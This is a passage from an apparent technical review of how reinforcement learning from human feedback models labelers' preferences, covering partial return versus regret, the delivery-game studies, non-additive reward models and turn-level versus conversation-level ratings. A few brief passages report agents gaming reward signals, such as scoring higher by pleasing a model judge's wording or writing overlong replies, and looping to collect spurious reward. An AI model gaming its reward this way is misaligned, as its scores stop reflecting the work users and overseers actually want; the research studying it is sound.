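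Regret is provably identifiable. A clip has zero regret only if every decision in it is the best available, so the clips that labelers rank highest contain only optimal decisions. Because the labels cover all possible clips, every optimal decision appears in at least one of these clips. Any two reward functions that reproduce the ranking must therefore agree about which decisions are optimal.

Partial return can fail this test, and a gamble shows how. An agent can take a safe option worth 0, or a gamble with a 50% chance of winning a prize and a 50% chance of losing 10 points. If the prize is 11, the gamble is worth 0.5 points on average and the agent should take it. If the prize is 9, the gamble is worth −0.5 and the agent should decline. Consider labelers who compare one-step clips and never make mistakes:

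| Prize | Best decision | Ranking by partial return | Ranking by regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Gamble | Win, safe option, loss | Win and loss tied, then safe option |
| 9 | Safe option | Win, safe option, loss | Safe option, then win and loss tied |

Labelers who compare partial returns give the same answers whether or not the agent should gamble, so nobody could tell from their labels whether it should. Labelers who compare regret give different answers in the two cases because they judge the decision, whatever its result.

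Labelers' occasional mistakes would in principle help reveal the size of the prize, since people confuse two clips more often when their values are close. But the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that labelers would choose the safe option over a win about 12 times in 100,000 if the prize were 9, and about 2 times in 100,000 if it were 11. A developer would need a very large number of labels to tell these rates apart.

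Something similar can happen without chance. Suppose an agent can end a task immediately and lose 3 points, or take a two-step route and lose 1 point per step. The longer route is better because the agent loses only 2 points in total. If the agent lost 2 points per step instead, the total would be 4 and it should end the task immediately. But in one-step clips, a step on the longer route looks better than the immediate exit in both cases. No clip shows the entire route, so even error-free labels based on partial return can't reveal which option loses fewer points overall. Knox and colleagues show how to build such a case for clips of any fixed length.

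Adding the same number to every reward causes a different problem, whether or not labelers make mistakes. An agent that loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal should get there as fast as it can. If a developer adds 2 points to every step, the agent gains 1 point per step and should never reach the goal. But every three-step clip gains the same 6 points, so the difference between any two clips' totals doesn't change, and neither does the predicted choice. Labels on clips of equal length therefore can't distinguish a reward function that makes an agent finish from one that makes it stall.

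This matters only when runs can differ in length, as they can in most tasks that end in success or failure. Knox and colleagues report that it badly affected their experiments. They suspect it helps explain why researchers in this field, including Christiano and colleagues, often make every run the same length.

Finally, if people judge clips by partial return, one-step clips can't reveal how much the future matters. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 called the discount factor. Suppose an agent can have 5 points now or 10 points three steps later. With γ at 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29, so the agent should wait. With γ at 0.5, it is worth only 1.25, so the agent should take the 5 points. In a one-step clip, t is 0 and γ⁰ is 1, so the discount factor doesn't affect the partial return or the labels based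 on it. It can still affect the regret of a single step, because V and Q both include future rewards.

### Chat replies as one-step clips

In ordinary chat labeling, a labeler compares two replies to the same prompt, and each reply is a clip one step long. The program writes its reply a piece at a time, but the user reacts only when the reply is complete, so the whole reply counts as one action.

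Developers still have to choose a discount factor. The usual training procedure ends each episode after one reply, which in effect sets the discount factor to zero. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) call this an unexplained decision for systems that hold conversations.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to plan a conference trip. One reply gives an itinerary immediately, and another asks whether the ticket must be refundable. The question has little value on its own, but it may lead to a much better plan two turns later. If the score measures only a reply's immediate value, training doesn't reward the question for improving the later plan.

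The regret account interprets the same procedure more favorably. A labeler may choose the question because they expect it to lead to a better plan. In that case the score already accounts for what comes later, and the chatbot can give the highest-scoring reply at each turn. Knox and colleagues point out in the 2023 paper that the developer could run the same code and wouldn't need to choose a discount factor.

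But this interpretation depends on labelers thinking about later turns. Bai and colleagues' labelers often didn't even test the web links in a reply, so they probably didn't routinely think several turns ahead.

### The delivery game

To see which account fits real people better, Knox and colleagues built a simple driving game and recruited players on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for short online tasks. The player steers a delivery van around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points, hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Each move deducts 1 point on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Some squares also contain a coin that adds 1 point or a roadblock that deducts 1.

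The researchers described the points as dollars and taught the rules through practice maps. Each person then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. The researchers discarded "can't tell" answers, along with all data from people who did badly on a comprehension test or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding it. This left 1,812 preferences from 50 subjects.

They scored each account's predictions with the same penalty, or loss, that developers use to train reward models, so lower is better. The third column below converts the average loss back into a typical probability.

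| Prediction | Average loss | Typical probability given to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's answers better than partial return did, but neither predicted them very well. Some of the remaining loss comes from answers of "same", for which the loss is always at least 0.69. The rest presumably reflects mistakes and considerations that neither formula includes.

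Another test supports the claim that people look beyond the rewards in a clip. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, subjects tended to choose the clip in which the van's prospects improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3.

The researchers then used the preferences to train agents. With about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret formula produced a near-optimal agent more often than the standard formula did. With about 180 or more, both formulas always did, although regret usually still did slightly better. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons solely to improve the standard formula's results. Without that batch, the standard formula produced agents that did worse than moving at random.

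These results show that people in this game considered where a clip began and ended. They don't show that labelers can infer a decision's distant effects in general, because the subjects knew exactly what each event was worth and every move had a certain result. The game also can't show whether people judged the van's decisions or its final position, because without chance the two give the same score. However, the researchers had deliberately made the best route hard to find, so regret did better even though its assumption about labelers was only partly true.

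### Whole runs and shared starting points

The two formulas make the same prediction about some complete runs. If two runs start in the same state, V(s₀) is the same for both. If both continue to the end of the task, no reward remains and V(sₙ) is zero. As long as every action's result is deterministic, the runs then differ in regret by the same amount as they differ in partial return.

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) rely on this equivalence in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. They needed simulated labelers that behave like people, but regret took too much computation to calculate in their tasks, so they compared total rewards over entire runs. This made each label harder to learn from. One task simulates insulin dosing for a patient with diabetes over 5,760 time steps, and a single preference between two such runs gives little indication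 of which doses were good. The researchers suspect this is why their results were noisy.

The equivalence does not hold when chance affects the outcome. A run that wins a gamble has a higher total than one that loses it, but the decision to gamble was equally good in both. Real agents deal with airlines, websites and conference organizers, so two runs can include the same decisions and end differently. The equivalence is also only between formulas, and a labeler who judges a run by its peak and its end may follow neither formula.

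Many researchers still compare clips and add up the rewards. In the driving and navigation-style setup of *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), labelers see two clips with the same starting point, goal and obstacles, and the reward model sums its per-step predictions. The shared starting point removes V(s₀) from the comparison but leaves V(sₙ), so the standard formula still gives an agent no credit for ending its clip closer to the goal.

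### Labelers who misjudge the future

The regret model assumes that labelers can recognize a good decision. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic when labelers lack expertise. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, consider the assumption a serious weakness, because people often want AI to make decisions that they can't make well themselves.

In their example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly and loses 1 point per step. In one clip it takes a single step away from the treasure, to the left edge of a grid. In the other it takes two steps toward the treasure. A labeler who mistakenly believes that the left edge connects to the right one, as in some video games, will choose the step to the left as a shortcut. If a program learns from this choice using the regret formula and a correct map of the grid, it can fit the choice only by assigning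 a large reward to the left edge. It therefore learns the wrong goal, even though the labeler was mistaken only about the grid.

Marklund and Van Roy propose adding the labeler's own forecast to the partial return:

score = partial return + labeler's estimate of the reward still to come

They call this the bootstrapped return. The program learns both the rewards and the forecast from the labels, and the forecast doesn't need to be accurate. In the grid example, the mistaken belief appears as a high forecast at the left edge, while the reward stays with the treasure. A chess player may prefer clips in which the opponent loses a queen. The program should treat that preference as a forecast of winning and reward only the win.

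They prove that this separation works under two assumptions. A reward function must be able to express what the person wants, and the person must compare clips by imagining a consistent way for events to continue. If people judge clips by partial return alone, the method still recovers suitable rewards. But fitting a partial-return model to the judgments of people who forecast what comes next can produce the wrong goal.

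The proof requires the labeler to believe that a clip's effects on the future eventually wear off, which limits how well it applies to the problem of delayed consequences. This condition may suit a robot that can always walk back across a grid, but it fits poorly with actions whose effects can be permanent, such as deleting someone's files.

Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, also assume that labelers make forecasts, but about a different agent. Under the regret account, a labeler considers what an ideal agent could achieve from the end of the clip. Assmus and colleagues assume that the labeler estimates, with some error, how the agent they are watching will continue. These forecasts can differ a good deal, just as a chess position may be winning for a grandmaster but losing for a beginner. Predicting the agent being watched takes less knowledge, and the clip gives some evidence of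 how it behaves.

This account also gives a reason to avoid both very short and very long clips. Assmus and colleagues show that, when labelers watch a fixed total number of steps, the possible error has two parts. One grows with the square root of clip length, because longer clips mean fewer comparisons. The other comes from the labeler's mistaken forecast and shrinks as clips get longer, because the forecast then covers a later, more heavily discounted future. With a discount factor of 0.99, going from 5 to 50 steps roughly triples the first part and cuts the second by a little over a third. The best length depends on how bad the forecasts are and how many steps labelers can watch. In a simulation of a running robot, longer clips became the better choice as the total number of steps labelers watched grew.

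In further robot simulations, their method of comparing clips tended to gain an advantage over methods that compare entire runs as the runs got longer. This counts against the idea that comparing longer stretches is always better. But the labels came from a program that calculated each forecast from what actually happened in the rest of the run, which a person who sees only the clip doesn't know. The experiments therefore suggest that comparing clips can work well when the labeler knows what comes next, but they don't show how well people can guess it.

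Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, apply similar reasoning to the steps a language model writes while solving a problem. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue and compares it with other approaches. The reader can therefore prefer a promising first step before it has produced anything useful. Their method scores each step by comparing the best achievable result with the result the model that wrote it would be likely to achieve.

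The reported training improvements on mathematics benchmarks and human preference data don't establish that people judge partial solutions by imagining the rest. In the formal setup, the judges receive the complete solutions before comparing parts of them, so they may not have to imagine the rest.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Training on the assumption that people judge clips by partial return works well, even if people don't judge them that way. A 2023 paper by Knox and colleagues offers an explanation. The standard method assigns each step a number so that the sums predict people's choices. If people compare regret, the method learns the negative of each step's regret, which is called the advantage. Developers then treat this number as a reward.

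In theory the mistake is harmless. The best action in any state has an advantage of exactly 0, and every other action has a negative one, so an agent maximizes the sum of advantages by always choosing the best action, which gives a total of 0. The discount factor doesn't matter either, because an agent that acts optimally gets 0 at every later step. Training can even go faster, since the agent gets immediate feedback on whether an action was good instead of waiting for its results. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026), which treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream accounts, cites the same conclusion, that maximizing the learned function leads to equivalent optimal behavior.

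But that conclusion requires the best action in every state to score 0, and a learned advantage is only approximate. If small errors give each lap of a loop a total of +0.1, then without discounting, an agent can collect an unlimited score by circling forever. If every loop has a negative total instead, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue.

In small grid worlds with simulated labels, Knox and colleagues compared agents that treated the learned advantage as a reward with agents that chose the action with the highest learned advantage. Their performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 training runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total learned advantage correctly predicted which would do better. Adding clips that continue after the end of the task, where every further step is worth 0, brought the learned advantages of the best actions closer to 0 but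 didn't eliminate the errors.

The success of RLHF is weak evidence that people compare partial returns, because the method often can succeed when they don't. A poor description of labelers also won't necessarily produce a poor agent. The clearest risk is for agents that decide when to stop, because a small error in the scores can make them quit early or continue indefinitely.

A learned advantage is also limited because it describes which actions were good under the conditions the labelers had in mind. If an airline starts refunding all its tickets, buying one without asking becomes less risky, and the old advantage is out of date. A true reward function would still apply, because it describes what the traveler wants.

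### Teaching labelers to fit the formula

Developers could also try to change how people label. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used versions of the delivery game to test whether they could change how people express a preference without changing their goals.

In one experiment, the researchers displayed either the partial return or the regret of each clip, without telling people to use it. Each group had around 40 people, and both displays moved choices toward the matching formula. Showing people these scores can't work in practice, because a developer who could calculate them would already know the reward function. In another experiment, the researchers taught people to calculate one of the two scores, gave them practice with feedback, and then asked them to compare 50 pairs of clips. Another group learned to do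 this in the delivery game but had to apply it to a new game about a spaceship. The researchers also tested changing only the question they asked people.

| Intervention | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the score | Yes | Yes |
| Training in the same game | Yes | Yes |
| Training in a different game | Yes | No |
| Changing the question | Yes, but small | Too small to be conclusive |

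The training results support the earlier proofs. People trained to compare partial returns did so more consistently, but the agents trained on their labels did comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to the labels' inability to distinguish between certain goals. Training people to use regret, by contrast, led to better agents.

Regret was harder to carry over to the spaceship game, and people in that group reported more trouble concentrating. They may also have had less room to change, since even the untrained group's choices fit regret more closely than the trained group's choices fit partial return.

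In the question experiment, the researchers asked one group "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" to encourage them to compare partial returns, and another "Which path reflects better decision-making?" to encourage them to compare regret. They asked the control group which path they preferred. With only nine people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

The researchers then added tunnels that sent the van to a random exit, so that a good decision could turn out badly. This let them separate judgments about decisions from judgments about where the van ended up. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping to draw attention to the van's final position. This wording did not reliably shift answers toward the final position, but it did shift them toward regret. The wording of a question can evidently change what people compare, though not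 always as intended.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers could deliberately collect both kinds of judgment. Labels about outcomes show that winning a lottery is better than losing it, and those about decisions show whether buying a lottery ticket was sensible. For the conference trip, one labeler could judge how things stood after step eight and another whether the agent should have bought the ticket without asking. Since rewording the question had such small effects, developers would probably also need to give labelers some training to get two clearly different sets of answers.

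## Reward models that do not simply add up the steps

Partial return and regret score each step differently, but both add up the step scores to get the value of a clip. The cold-water and film experiments suggest that people don't judge a sequence this way. Several groups have built reward models that replace the plain sum. These models sometimes train better agents, but it is less clear whether that is because they describe human judgment more accurately.

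### Two assumptions behind the sum

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) identifies two assumptions in the standard formula. The first is that a step's score depends only on the current situation and action, which makes the reward Markovian. The second is that people weigh every step equally when they judge a clip.

A reward that also depends on earlier events is non-Markovian. On the conference trip, a hotel booking is useful if the agent has found a flight and useless if no flight is available. A reward model given only the booking must score it the same in both cases.

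Bewley and Lecue (2022), in *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, add up the scores for each step. They defend this only as simple and mathematically convenient, since it gives ordinary reinforcement learning algorithms the step-by-step scores they need, and they concede that it may seriously misdescribe human judgment. To reduce the problem, they showed people two videos side by side, looping with no time limit, so that nobody had to judge the early part from memory.

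### Where addition fails

The cold-water experiment shows what goes wrong. Let S be the total score of the first 60 seconds and E the total score of the extra, slightly warmer 30 seconds. The short trial is worth S and the long one S + E, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(long over short) = exp(S + E) / (exp(S + E) + exp(S)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−E))

S cancels out, so E must be positive if most people choose the long trial. With 22 of 32 students choosing it, the best fit is E = ln(22/10), or about 0.79. The model therefore assigns a positive reward to half a minute in painfully cold water. It would predict that people prefer that half minute to no cold water at all, and an agent trained on it would try to prolong the pain, since ten more minutes at the same rate would add about 16 points.

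The students presumably liked the ending because it followed something worse. A Markovian score can't express that, since it gives the same water the same score whatever came before.

A second example shows that order matters too. Suppose people judge three runs by the average of their peak and end, and higher numbers are better:

| Quality of each step | Sum | Average of peak and end |
|---|---|---|
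| 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 |
| 1, 1, 5, 5 | 12 | 5 |
| 5, 5, 1, 1 | 12 | 3 |

The sum predicts an even split between any two of these runs. If choices follow the last column, 88% will favor 1, 1, 5, 5 over the steady run. An additive model can match this by raising the score of a top-quality step from 5 to 6, which brings the total to 14. But 5, 5, 1, 1 contains the same steps, so its total also rises to 14. The model then wrongly predicts that 88% will prefer that run to the steady one. An additive model gives these two reordered runs equal totals whatever the step scores are, so it cannot match the choices for both.

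### Giving the reward model a memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each step's score depend on a hidden memory, h:

value of a run = R(s₀, a₀, h₁) + R(s₁, a₁, h₂) + …

Each new memory depends on the previous one and on the latest state and action. The memory can stand for a fact about the world, such as whether the agent has picked up a key, or for something in the judge's mind, such as mood or a tendency to dwell on the worst moment. The mathematics is the same either way, but the memory must not influence what happens next. This condition holds for someone watching a video, but not for a chatbot user whose annoyance affects their next message.

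The program has to learn both the memory and the step scores from labels on complete runs. Early and colleagues treat this as multiple-instance learning, in which a program gets one label for a group of items (here, the steps of a run) and infers what each item contributed. They use an LSTM, a neural network that processes the steps in order and carries a summary forward. In the version that worked best overall, the network scores each step from that summary and the step itself, then adds up the scores.

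They tested this on five simulated tasks. In one, a treasure was worth nothing unless the agent had already collected a key, but the reward model saw only the agent's position. The additive model's average squared error in predicting a run's total score was 7.76, compared with 0.39 for the version that performed best overall. In another task, a spacecraft had to land, wait on the pad, then take off again and hover. Only agents trained with that same version reliably learned to hover.

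These results show that such a model can recover a dependence on history when there is one. They don't show that people's labels have this dependence, because a program produced all the labels from rules that Early and colleagues designed to include it. The labels were also exact total scores, which are much more informative than a choice between two clips.

### Weighting the important moments

Preference Transformer drops both assumptions and learns from ordinary comparisons. It scores a clip as

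value of a clip = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

One part of the network processes the steps in order and gives each one a score r that depends on all the steps up to that point. Another part compares every step with every other one and gives each a weight w that depends on the entire clip, including what comes later. The weights add up to 1, so the result is a weighted average, which can approximate the peak-end rule. With weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the run 1, 1, 5, 5 has a value of 4.2, while the steady run still has a value of 3.

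In a maze task, the learned weights jumped when the simulated robot made a crucial turn or flipped onto its back. But Kim and colleagues used the weights only to explain the labels. They trained the agent on the unweighted scores, so moments that mattered greatly to the labeler got no extra weight in training.

They compared the method with an additive model on simulated tasks, using the same human labels for both, which they provided themselves. *Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) later reports results on two of the three groups of tasks for an additive model that was tuned more carefully and also trained on shorter pieces cut from the clips. The table gives average scores, where higher is better.

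| Tasks | Original additive model | Preference Transformer | Carefully tuned additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 20.2 | 49.3 | Not tested |
| Running and hopping | 62.4 | 83.7 | 87.8 |
| Robot arm | 72.8 | 74.7 | 79.7 |

The tuned additive model beat Preference Transformer on five of the eight tasks where both had results. Tuning and shorter pieces together raised the additive model's score on one hopping task from 12 to 70. Much of Preference Transformer's original advantage outside the mazes therefore came from being compared with a weak additive model.

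The maze result has not been replicated consistently either. For *Uni-RLHF* (2024), about 100 crowd workers with no background in robotics labeled clips from many of the same tasks. With the reinforcement learning algorithm that Kim and colleagues had used, the additive model averaged 51.7 on the same four mazes and a similar transformer averaged 51.1. With two other algorithms, the transformer had the higher average in every group of tasks, sometimes by a wide margin. The transformer's benefit seems to depend heavily on the rest of the training setup.

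Even a real improvement wouldn't prove that people judge non-additively. Preference Transformer also did well when a program chose the clip with the higher sum, the rule the additive model assumes. Kim and colleagues suspect that including the history helps the model produce scores that are easier for an agent to learn from. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the effect varied widely across a different set of robot tasks with computer-generated labels. With 500 labels, Preference Transformer raised the success rate at pulling a lever from 51% to 82% but lowered it at sweeping from 80% to 43%.

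The clearest evidence that reward models benefit from using history comes from a trick that requires counting. Kim and colleagues used 300 human comparisons to train a one-legged robot to do a double backflip, which the agent with the additive model failed to learn. The robot's current position doesn't show whether it is on its first or second rotation.

### What people think before they step in

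Corrections also show how judgments develop, because people choose when to make them. Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, analyzed 876 corrections by 120 people who were supervising a robotic arm as it picked up and placed objects. They compared two hypotheses about the moments before a correction, one in which the person's opinion of the robot falls steadily and one in which it rises to a peak and then falls. They call the second the peak-and-drop hypothesis and base it loosely on the peak-end rule.

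They converted each idea into preferences between neighboring moments. Under steady decline, every moment is better than the one after it, while under peak-and-drop, moments get better until the peak and worse after it. They then trained a model on each set of preferences and used it to infer the goal of the task and predict when the person would step in.

Steady decline did better on both tests. In the trials used to choose between versions of the models, its predictions of when people would intervene were off by 0.94 seconds on average, compared with 1.11 for peak-and-drop. Shuffling the learned values made both models' predictions worse, so the order of events mattered. The result does not rule out peak-and-drop, which is harder to fit because it also has to estimate where each peak lies.

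The study gives a value to each moment and, when it scores a whole movement, takes the plain average. It therefore doesn't test the peak-end rule, which concerns how people sum up an episode afterward, or show a gain from abandoning additivity. Wang and Fitzgerald also didn't train a robot on the learned values, so the effect of those values on behavior is unknown.

### Restoring the sum

Whether a reward is additive depends partly on what the state includes. If a robot's state includes a count of its rotations, an ordinary step score can reward the second rotation. Similarly, when Early and colleagues train agents, they add the learned memory to what the agent observes, which makes the reward Markovian again.

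Even the peak-end rule can be written as a sum of step scores if the state includes the best moment so far and the current verdict. Each step's score is then the change in the verdict. For 1, 1, 5, 5, the verdict after each step is 1, 1, 5 and 5, so the changes are 1, 0, 4 and 0, which add up to 5, as in the table. For 5, 5, 1, 1, the changes are 5, 0, −2 and 0, which add up to 3, also as in the table.

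The objection to additive models therefore applies when the state leaves out something that the judge remembers. A language model that reads the complete log has most of that information, and a chatbot's reward model usually gives the whole text one score instead of adding up steps. A robot's reward model that receives only the current position is much more likely to have this problem.

*RLAF* (2025) uses an automaton, a simple machine that tracks the agent's progress through a task, to generate the preferences. This avoids human labels, but someone still has to decide what the automaton remembers, so the task must have stages that a person can specify. *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* (Zhang and Ying, 2024) avoids step scores. Its method makes a small random change to the agent, has people compare runs from before and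 after, and adjusts the agent toward the version they prefer. It needs many comparisons, and if people overvalue endings, it will still adjust the agent to favor good endings.

### Learning the bias along with the preference

A reward model that predicts labels more accurately may be a worse training target. For example, a run with steps worth 4, 4, 4 and 4 has a sum of 16, while a run with steps worth 0, 0, 0 and 5 has a sum of 5. But the average of the peak and end values is 4 for the first run and 5 for the second, so an agent trained to maximize that average would neglect most of the job and put its effort into the last step.

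Early and colleagues raise this problem with a holiday planner that learns from star ratings and could earn more stars by spending the budget on a few key moments. They leave open whether it should, but argue that the reward model needs to include the bias either way. Otherwise the bias distorts the step scores, as when the additive model treats cold water as pleasant. A model that separates the bias from the step scores would let a developer keep the scores and discard the bias. Preference Transformer's unused weights might separate them, but nothing in its training ensures that the weights, rather than the scores, capture the bias.

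It is also hard to tell which part is bias. The labelers in Knox and colleagues' delivery game cared where a clip ended, which is sensible. A labeler who favors a strong ending may have forgotten the beginning, may expect good things to follow, or may care mainly about the result, and the same comparisons fit all three explanations.

An agent can also overvalue peaks without learning this from people. In *Trace-Mediated Peak Bias*, Veselý, Todorov and colleagues (2026) presented a small neural network with two ten-step paths whose rewards were additive. The first gave a reward of 2 at every step, for a total of 20. The second gave 10 at the third step and 6 at the last, for a total of 16. Under some settings of a common method for passing credit back to earlier steps, the network rated the second path higher. Switching to a training algorithm that evens out large updates removed the error.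 A trained agent's preference for peaks therefore doesn't by itself show that its reward model copied a human bias.

No experiment appears to have shown a language-model agent learning to polish its endings because its reward model had learned this bias from people. The closest evidence concerns the preferences of model judges. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a defect-finding agent whose score rose because the judge favored its wording, while its precision stayed the same. In *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026), models trained against a small model judge learned to write overlong replies and repeat recent turns.

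Model judges may err in the opposite direction. Wang and colleagues found that judges often failed to penalize a safety violation at the end of a long run if the earlier turns had gone well. An agent trained against such a judge could earn more reward for starting well than for finishing well.

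## Rating each turn and rating the whole interaction

Someone collecting labels on conversations can ask raters to judge each reply, the whole conversation, or both. If the average reply rating always matched the overall rating, either method would work, but rating replies would produce more labels per conversation. Researchers studying web search, voice assistants and chatbots have collected both kinds of rating, so the two can be compared.

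### From single ratings to a final verdict

*Towards Designing Better Session Search Evaluation Metrics* (2018) reports a laboratory experiment in which people worked on complex search tasks that took several queries. They rated the usefulness of documents, their satisfaction with each query and their satisfaction with the whole session. Satisfaction with a query depended mainly on the most useful document they had opened, while satisfaction with the session followed the most recent queries. *Investigating Cognitive Effects in Session-level Search User Satisfaction* (2019) reports a later experiment, in which session satisfaction correlated most closely with the last query. People's satisfaction with one query also depended on the other queries in the session.

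People may give the last query more weight because of how they remember the search, as seems to happen with painful medical procedures. The emphasis may also be reasonable, since people often stop searching once they find what they need, so the last query is the one that succeeded. A correlation can't show which explanation is correct, or whether both are.

Studies disagree about which part of a conversation counts most toward its overall rating, but two found that later turns tend to count more. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022), in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem*, had crowdworkers chat with a chatbot for six turns, rating each reply as it arrived and the whole chat at the end. Ratings of later replies tended to predict the final rating better. Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2022), in *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems*, studied 40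 conversations about which movie to watch and found that a successful suggestion in the final turn counted for more than earlier ones.

Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, found the opposite. Over 45 days, 51 people brought their own questions to 25 others who acted as search assistants. After each of the 1,131 conversations, the users rated every reply and then the whole conversation. The researchers paired satisfying and unsatisfying conversations by the same user and tried to identify the satisfying one from the reply ratings. They were right for 86.6% of pairs when they simply averaged the ratings, compared with 50% for guessing. Weighting the ratings by each reply's position raised this to 87.8%, and the best weightings favored early replies.

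This result strongly supports the plain average, but the conversations had only about three replies each, so the beginning and the end had little chance to differ. The users also rated each conversation right after rating its parts, which Chu and colleagues acknowledge encouraged consistent answers.

Siro and colleagues found a weaker link between ratings of single replies and ratings of the whole conversation. The relevance of single replies correlated at 0.56 with people's overall impression, while task completion over the whole conversation correlated at 0.83. Of the relevant replies, 96% came from conversations that people found satisfactory, but so did 43% of the irrelevant ones, so people often forgave a bad reply. The comparison somewhat favors the questions about the whole conversation, because people rated only three selected replies per conversation.

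### Ratings by people who were not there

Developers usually pay people who weren't part of the conversations to label them, so it also matters which kind of rating those people can get right. *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation* (Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues, 2019) tested this with Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa. Eight users pursued 30 goals. For half of the goals they rated each response by itself, and for the other half they rated the interaction so far after every turn. Annotators then rated the same turns in the same two ways.

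| What people rated | Correlation between annotators and users | Correlation among annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Each response | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| The dialogue so far | 0.36 | 0.26 |

A follow-up paper by Bodigutla, Polymenakos and Matsoukas (2019), *Multi-domain Conversation Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, revises the lower row to 0.32 and 0.20. It suggests that continually updating a judgment, as the belief-adjustment model describes, demands too much of annotators. The annotators also could hardly agree on where one interaction ended and the next began. In six of the eight kinds of task, requests were treated as independent, so "the dialogue so far" could be a series of unrelated requests. The result is therefore weaker evidence about long tasks with one goal, such as arranging a trip.

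The annotators who rated single responses also had the advantage of being able to read the entire conversation, and they were instructed to consider how the user reacted next. If a user immediately rephrased a request, the annotator knew that the response had failed. Because the annotators knew what followed each response, their ratings were not snapshot labels in the usual sense.

In the follow-up paper, ten users gave 1,042 ratings of complete conversations. A program that predicted whether they were satisfied was right 68% of the time without estimated ratings of the individual responses, and 79% of the time when it was also given the average of those estimates. A simpler program had reached 73% without the estimates, so the improvement over that program was 6 points. The correlation between predictions and the users' exact ratings rose only from 0.58 to 0.60.

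In the study by Chu and colleagues, outsiders were much worse than users at identifying the more satisfying conversation, although they read each conversation in full before rating its replies. A plain average of their reply ratings was right in 67% of pairs, and their verdicts on whole conversations were right in 65%. When the outsiders met to discuss their disagreements, they became almost unanimous about whole conversations, but their accuracy rose only to 69%. Close agreement among labelers therefore doesn't show that they have understood what the user thought.

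The researchers examined 33 conversations in which the two sides' ratings differed by at least two grades on a five-grade scale. The user was less satisfied in 29 of them. Users complained most often that replies were too short. They sometimes complained that replies were too long or too slow, and someone reading a log afterward doesn't experience that delay.

### Telling two chatbots apart

Smith and colleagues compared four main ways of collecting ratings on three pairs of chatbots. In each pair, they expected one chatbot to be better because it wrote longer replies, was a larger model, or had extra training on conversations. The table gives the percentage of contests this chatbot won when people judged which one they would prefer.

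| Advantage of the expected winner | Choosing between replies during a chat | Comparing two finished chats | Rating single replies | Rating finished chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer replies | 74 | 77 | 55 | 58 |
| Larger model | 49 | 56 | 59 | 60 |
| Extra training | 93 | 70 | 64 | 71 |

No method was best for all three pairs. The chatbot without extra training often wrote replies that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suspect that this was obvious to someone in the middle of a chat but easier to overlook for someone reading a finished one. The larger model's advantage was slight and showed up a little more clearly in judgments of whole chats.

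The differences in the first row probably arise because length is easy to notice when two options are side by side. Hsee found a similar effect of side-by-side comparison with dictionaries.

### Why asking continuously does not solve the problem

People who rate an interaction continuously don't have to remember it, so their ratings might seem more trustworthy. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) examined data from an experiment in which 50 people watched agents learn to bowl, find treasure and play hide-and-seek, and continuously scored them between −1 and 1 for five or ten minutes per game. Each score applies to a clip of three images and the agent's actions.

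Ji and Chen used an image-recognition model to arrange each person's clips so that similar ones lay close together. In the treasure and hide-and-seek games, neighboring clips often had very different scores. This pattern was less clear in bowling. For one evaluator, they also show pairs of nearly identical clips, at least 100 time steps apart, with sharply different scores.

They suspect that people's expectations rise during training. An agent that wanders around gets praise at first, but later people expect it to head for the goal. The data don't show how much of the variation comes from rising expectations and how much from lapses of attention. Some of the variation might not be inconsistency, since searching a corner that was worth searching once is pointless by the third time.

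With any of these causes, a reward model that receives only the clip gets contradictory scores for the same input. Ji and Chen therefore compare scores only if the person gave them within the same five seconds. Ten consecutive scores yield 45 pairs of clips, and they count a difference smaller than 5% of the scale as a tie. They then train a reward model on these pairs with the Bradley-Terry formula.

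With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this method produced better agents in all three games than training a model to predict the raw scores. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Having the 50 people's separate reward models vote on each pair did better than both methods in every game. Agents did worse when Ji and Chen removed the five-second limit, which supports their view that scores given far apart in time aren't comparable.

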